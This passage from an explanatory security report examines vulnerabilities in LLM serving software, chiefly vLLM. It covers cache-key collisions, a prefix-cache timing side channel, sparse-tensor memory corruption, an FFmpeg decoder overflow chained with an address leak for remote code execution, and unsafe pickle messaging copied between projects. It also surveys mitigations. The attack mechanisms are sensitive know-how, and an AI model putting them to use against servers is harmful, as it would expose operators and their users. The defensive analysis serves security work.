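| 2 wide, 3 high | 0, 255 / 0, 255 / 0, 255 | A black column beside a white one |
| 3 wide, 2 high | 0, 255, 0 / 255, 0, 255 | A checkerboard |

A stronger hash function wouldn't help, because it would receive the same six bytes for both images. If one user sent the columns and another then sent the checkerboard, vLLM could reuse the first image's results for the second. GitHub's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025) warns that someone could deliberately make images with different meanings but the same key.

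Images with a palette had a similar problem. Each pixel stores a position in a list of colours, so a red sign and a green sign can have identical pixel values and differ only in the list. Videos were affected because their dimensions were also missing from the key. Audio was unaffected because the loading library turns every recording into a single row of numbers.

This was vLLM's own mistake, since Pillow's function worked as intended. A test with two tiny images like these would have caught it.

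The two collision flaws are scored inconsistently in the official severity ratings. Both can make vLLM return work done for a different input, but the text flaw is rated as a small loss of integrity (data being wrong) with no loss of confidentiality, and the image flaw as the reverse.

### What a fast reply reveals

A prefix cache can leak information even when every match is correct. Reusing stored values shortens the wait for the first token, so a user who times the reply may learn that somebody else has sent the same opening text. Unlike the leaks through shared batches, this leak doesn't require the two requests to run at the same time.

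GitHub's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reports a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one Nvidia A100. The test measured how well the delay distinguished matches from non-matches, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 with eight matching tokens.

With one matching token, it was 0.571. According to the advisory, this is enough to distinguish them reasonably well, but it's close to guessing. It may be noise, because the test used two-token blocks and a single token can't fill one.

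With vLLM's usual 16-token blocks, an attacker would have to guess 16 tokens correctly before the reply became faster. The leak therefore works much better for confirming a suspected text than for discovering an unknown one. A standard letter in which only a name or a number varies would be more exposed than a freely written message. Delays from other traffic on a busy server would also make the speedup harder to measure.

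vLLM 0.9.0 lets a request include a secret value, called a salt, which is added to the calculation of the first key. Only requests with the same salt can share cached text. A service can give each customer a different salt, but customers then no longer save time by sharing cached text with each other.

### Tensors with impossible positions

Some services let users send prompt embeddings instead of text. These embeddings are the numbers that represent tokens inside the model. vLLM loads them as tensors, PyTorch's multi-dimensional arrays, and a flaw in the loading code let users corrupt the server's memory.

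PyTorch can store a tensor in sparse form, which records only the non-zero values and their positions. A list of five numbers might be stored as "7 at position 2". To restore the list, PyTorch reserves space for five numbers and writes 7 at position 2. If the stored position is 900 instead, PyTorch writes outside the reserved space unless it checks the position first, and this check is off by default.

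vLLM's developers had taken other precautions. They used a loading option that prevents a file from running arbitrary Python code, and they confirmed that the result was a tensor in one of three number formats. Neither precaution covered the positions. According to GitHub's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), any user with access to the affected interface could crash the server and might be able to run code on it.

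The vLLM project has given two accounts of when PyTorch's behaviour changed. The November 2025 advisory places the change in version 2.8.0, while GitHub's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) places it around version 2.0 and says it was made for performance. The two may describe different changes, since the November advisory specifically concerns loading tensors from a file.

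The repair took several attempts. Version 0.11.1 only turned off prompt embeddings by default, so anyone who needed the feature remained vulnerable. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-56340* lists versions before 0.13.0 as still lacking the check.

The flaw returned in another form when vLLM began turning PyTorch's check on before loading a tensor and restoring the previous setting afterwards. That setting applies to the whole process, so if two requests overlapped, one could turn the check off while the other was still loading its tensor. *CVE-2026-73557*, from the security company Rapid7, lists versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0 as affected. The cause resembles the flush-to-zero problem, where one package changed a setting that other code depended on.

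Refusing sparse tensors altogether might be a simpler fix. Prompt embeddings rarely consist mostly of zeros, so few users would have a reason to send them as sparse tensors.

### A video decoder inside another package

The most serious of the five flaws was in FFmpeg, video software that vLLM's developers did not choose directly. vLLM reads videos with OpenCV, which comes with its own copy of FFmpeg. In the 5.1 series of FFmpeg, the JPEG 2000 decoder could write a full-size layer of a picture into memory reserved for a layer a quarter of that size.

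Operating systems make this kind of overflow harder to exploit by placing a program's memory at random addresses. An attacker who doesn't know the addresses will usually just crash the program. But because of an unrelated flaw, when Pillow couldn't read an image, vLLM sent the user Pillow's error message, which included a memory address. According to NVD, the leak reduced the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about eight.

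An attacker who combined the two flaws could run commands on the server. PyPA's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026), from the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, rates the combination 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A default vLLM installation doesn't require users to log in, and setting an API key didn't fully prevent the attack. Servers that didn't run a video model were not affected.

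The error message became dangerous because another package in the same process had a memory error, though the message looks harmless on its own.

vLLM has inherited less dramatic flaws too. GitLab describes one that came from xgrammar, a library that makes a model's output follow a required format. The library cached every new format it received, so a stream of short requests could use up the server's memory. NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in a Linux distribution's security tracker, reports that versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 let people use the service without the required API key. The cause was the way Starlette, a web library, trusted information from the web server.

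### Unsafe code copied between serving programs

Developers can also take over a flaw by copying code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly the same unsafe message handling in serving software from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Modular, and in the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang.

Large models often run on several machines that exchange messages. The affected programs sent these messages with the ZeroMQ library and decoded them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickled data can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it. That is acceptable if the data comes from a trusted program, but these connections didn't check who had sent a message, so anyone who could connect might have been able to run code on the receiving machine.

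ZeroMQ's Python library makes this mistake easy because it has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Oligo Security's researchers criticise documentation that seldom warns about the risk.

| Software | Response, as Oligo Security reported it |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a JSON-based format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
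| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a cryptographic check of each message in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with the msgpack format in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Not fixed |

Oligo Security first found the problem in Meta's software, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (November 2025) traces it there. But most of the copying that Oligo documents was between other projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Max Server borrowed from both. This evidence doesn't show that vLLM's developers copied the code from Meta.

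The danger also depended on how each program used the code. In vLLM, the flaw affected machines that connect to a main server. PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) says an attacker who had already taken over the main server could use the flaw to reach those machines, although someone who could redirect network traffic might not need to take over the main server.

Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to live model servers. Many other programs use ZeroMQ, so the total is a poor guide to how many model servers were vulnerable. The company sells a product that detects such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but four of the projects changed their software.

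### The same kinds of flaw in 2017

Flaws like these are older than language-model services. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined the machine-learning frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch.

| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | More than 887,000 | 97 Python modules |
| Torch | More than 590,000 | 48 Lua modules |
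| Caffe | More than 127,000 | 137 libraries |

Researchers found dozens of flaws, 15 of which had received CVE numbers. All 15 were in packages that the machine-learning frameworks depended on, and 11 were in OpenCV.

One of the OpenCV flaws was in the code that reads BMP images. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for the list of colours but took the list's length from the file, so a malformed image could make it write past the end of that memory. Xiao and colleagues used a crafted image to gain remote control of a machine running one of Caffe's sample programs. The vLLM video flaw came more than eight years later and is similar. In both cases, a program running a model passed an untrusted file to OpenCV, and a decoder wrote more data than the reserved memory could hold.

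Another flaw was in NumPy's `pad()` function, which could loop forever if it received an empty list. A crafted sound file could therefore hang a TensorFlow program that classified city noises.

Xiao and colleagues also argued that an attacker could use a memory error to overwrite a classifier's answer or skip part of the model. They demonstrated a crash and a takeover of the machine, but not a changed answer. The missing demonstration matters mainly for flaws too limited to allow a full takeover, because an attacker who controls the machine can change any answer.

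These bugs were found mostly by fuzzing, which means running a program on many malformed inputs. Many fuzzers look for inputs that make the program run new parts of its code. This works well for image decoders but poorly for the model itself, because nearly every image passes through the same layers and so runs the same code.

### Why later counts differ so much

Later studies found many more flaws, but they counted different things. In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues searched the change histories of seven libraries for security-related words. They checked 5,609 changes by hand and counted 683 fixed vulnerabilities. Only 36 had CVE numbers, all in TensorFlow.

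The low number of CVEs could mean that most flaws go unreported, but it also reflects a broad definition of vulnerability. Memory problems were the largest group, at 33% of the total, but 133 of the 226 cases were memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Leaks can eventually crash a program but don't normally let an attacker take it over. Numeric problems made up another 28.9%. Most were whole numbers that grew too large for their format, and 30 were cases of insufficient precision.

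Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, studied 3,049 vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue and open-source projects. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories related to language-model software and found no new type of programming weakness specific to such software. The most common types included running code or commands supplied by an attacker and loading untrusted data unsafely. The study classifies vLLM's sparse-tensor flaw as unsafe loading of untrusted data.

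These totals can't show whether machine-learning software is becoming less secure, because a project with an active security team may publish more advisories than a neglected one with more flaws.

Automatic tools that search source code for security flaws may miss most of them. *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* tested five such tools on 410 known flaws in four libraries. Together, the tools found five of the flaws, or about 1.2% (the paper misprints this as 0.01%). According to the paper, the tools don't recognise TensorFlow's own checking commands and can't follow data from the user's program into the library's compiled code. Earlier research on conventional software found detection rates of 20% to 53%, but those figures aren't directly comparable because the 410 cases also included logic and performance faults.

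### What inventories, safer defaults and isolation could prevent

A dependency inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists a program's components and their versions. An operator can compare it with published vulnerabilities. Safer defaults and isolation can also help with flaws that nobody has reported yet. The table gives a rough assessment of how each measure would have worked for vLLM.

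| Flaw | Inventory of dependencies | Safer defaults | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable text keys | No help | Cryptographic hash prevents it | Separate caches protect other customers |
| Incomplete image keys | No help | No help | Separate caches protect other customers |
| Timing leak | No help | No sharing between customers prevents it | Separate caches prevent it |
| Sparse tensors | No help | Position check prevents it | Limits the damage |
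| Video decoder | Helps if it lists bundled code | Hiding error details makes an attack harder | Limits the damage |
| Copied message code | Usually no help | Safe message format prevents it | Private network blocks most attackers |

Inventories help least when a dependency works as documented. An inventory could show that a server used Python 3.12 and a recent PyTorch, but neither had a defect to look up. Copied code is also hard to find with an inventory, which normally lists packages but not where each file in them came from. The file that SGLang adapted from vLLM would count as part of SGLang.

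Even for the video flaw, the inventory would have to cover libraries bundled inside packages, because a list of vLLM's Python packages would include OpenCV but not the copy of FFmpeg inside it. The depth of the search also affected the 2017 figures. Xiao and colleagues counted Caffe's dependencies with a Linux tool that lists compiled libraries, but counted TensorFlow's and Torch's from the import commands in their source code, so the three numbers aren't directly comparable.

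An inventory is most useful to people who run vLLM without realising it. NVD lists five affected versions of Red Hat products that include vLLM. It published the video flaw on 2 February 2026 and was still adding links to Red Hat's fixes on 29 June. A customer who followed only vLLM's own releases could have assumed in February that the problem was solved.

Safer defaults are often slower. PyTorch's developers left the position check off for performance, and vLLM's maintainers avoided SHA-256 partly for the same reason. Faster settings may be sensible for a researcher loading their own files, but a public server accepts files from strangers. vLLM could have turned on the safer settings for data arriving over the network and kept the faster ones elsewhere.

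An operator could limit the damage from FFmpeg bugs, including ones nobody has predicted, by decoding videos in a separate process with few permissions. That process doesn't need access to the model's weights, other users' prompts or passwords for other systems, so an attacker who exploited FFmpeg would gain much less. Passing the decoded frames to the model would add some delay, and the attacker might still be able to alter other users' videos if everyone shared one decoder.

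vLLM's maintainers used isolation to repair another pickle flaw, CVE-2025-47277, which three parties had reported independently. According to PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), vLLM now accepts the connections concerned only on the private network that the operator has configured. This blocks outsiders but still leaves the machines exposed to an attacker who is already inside that network.
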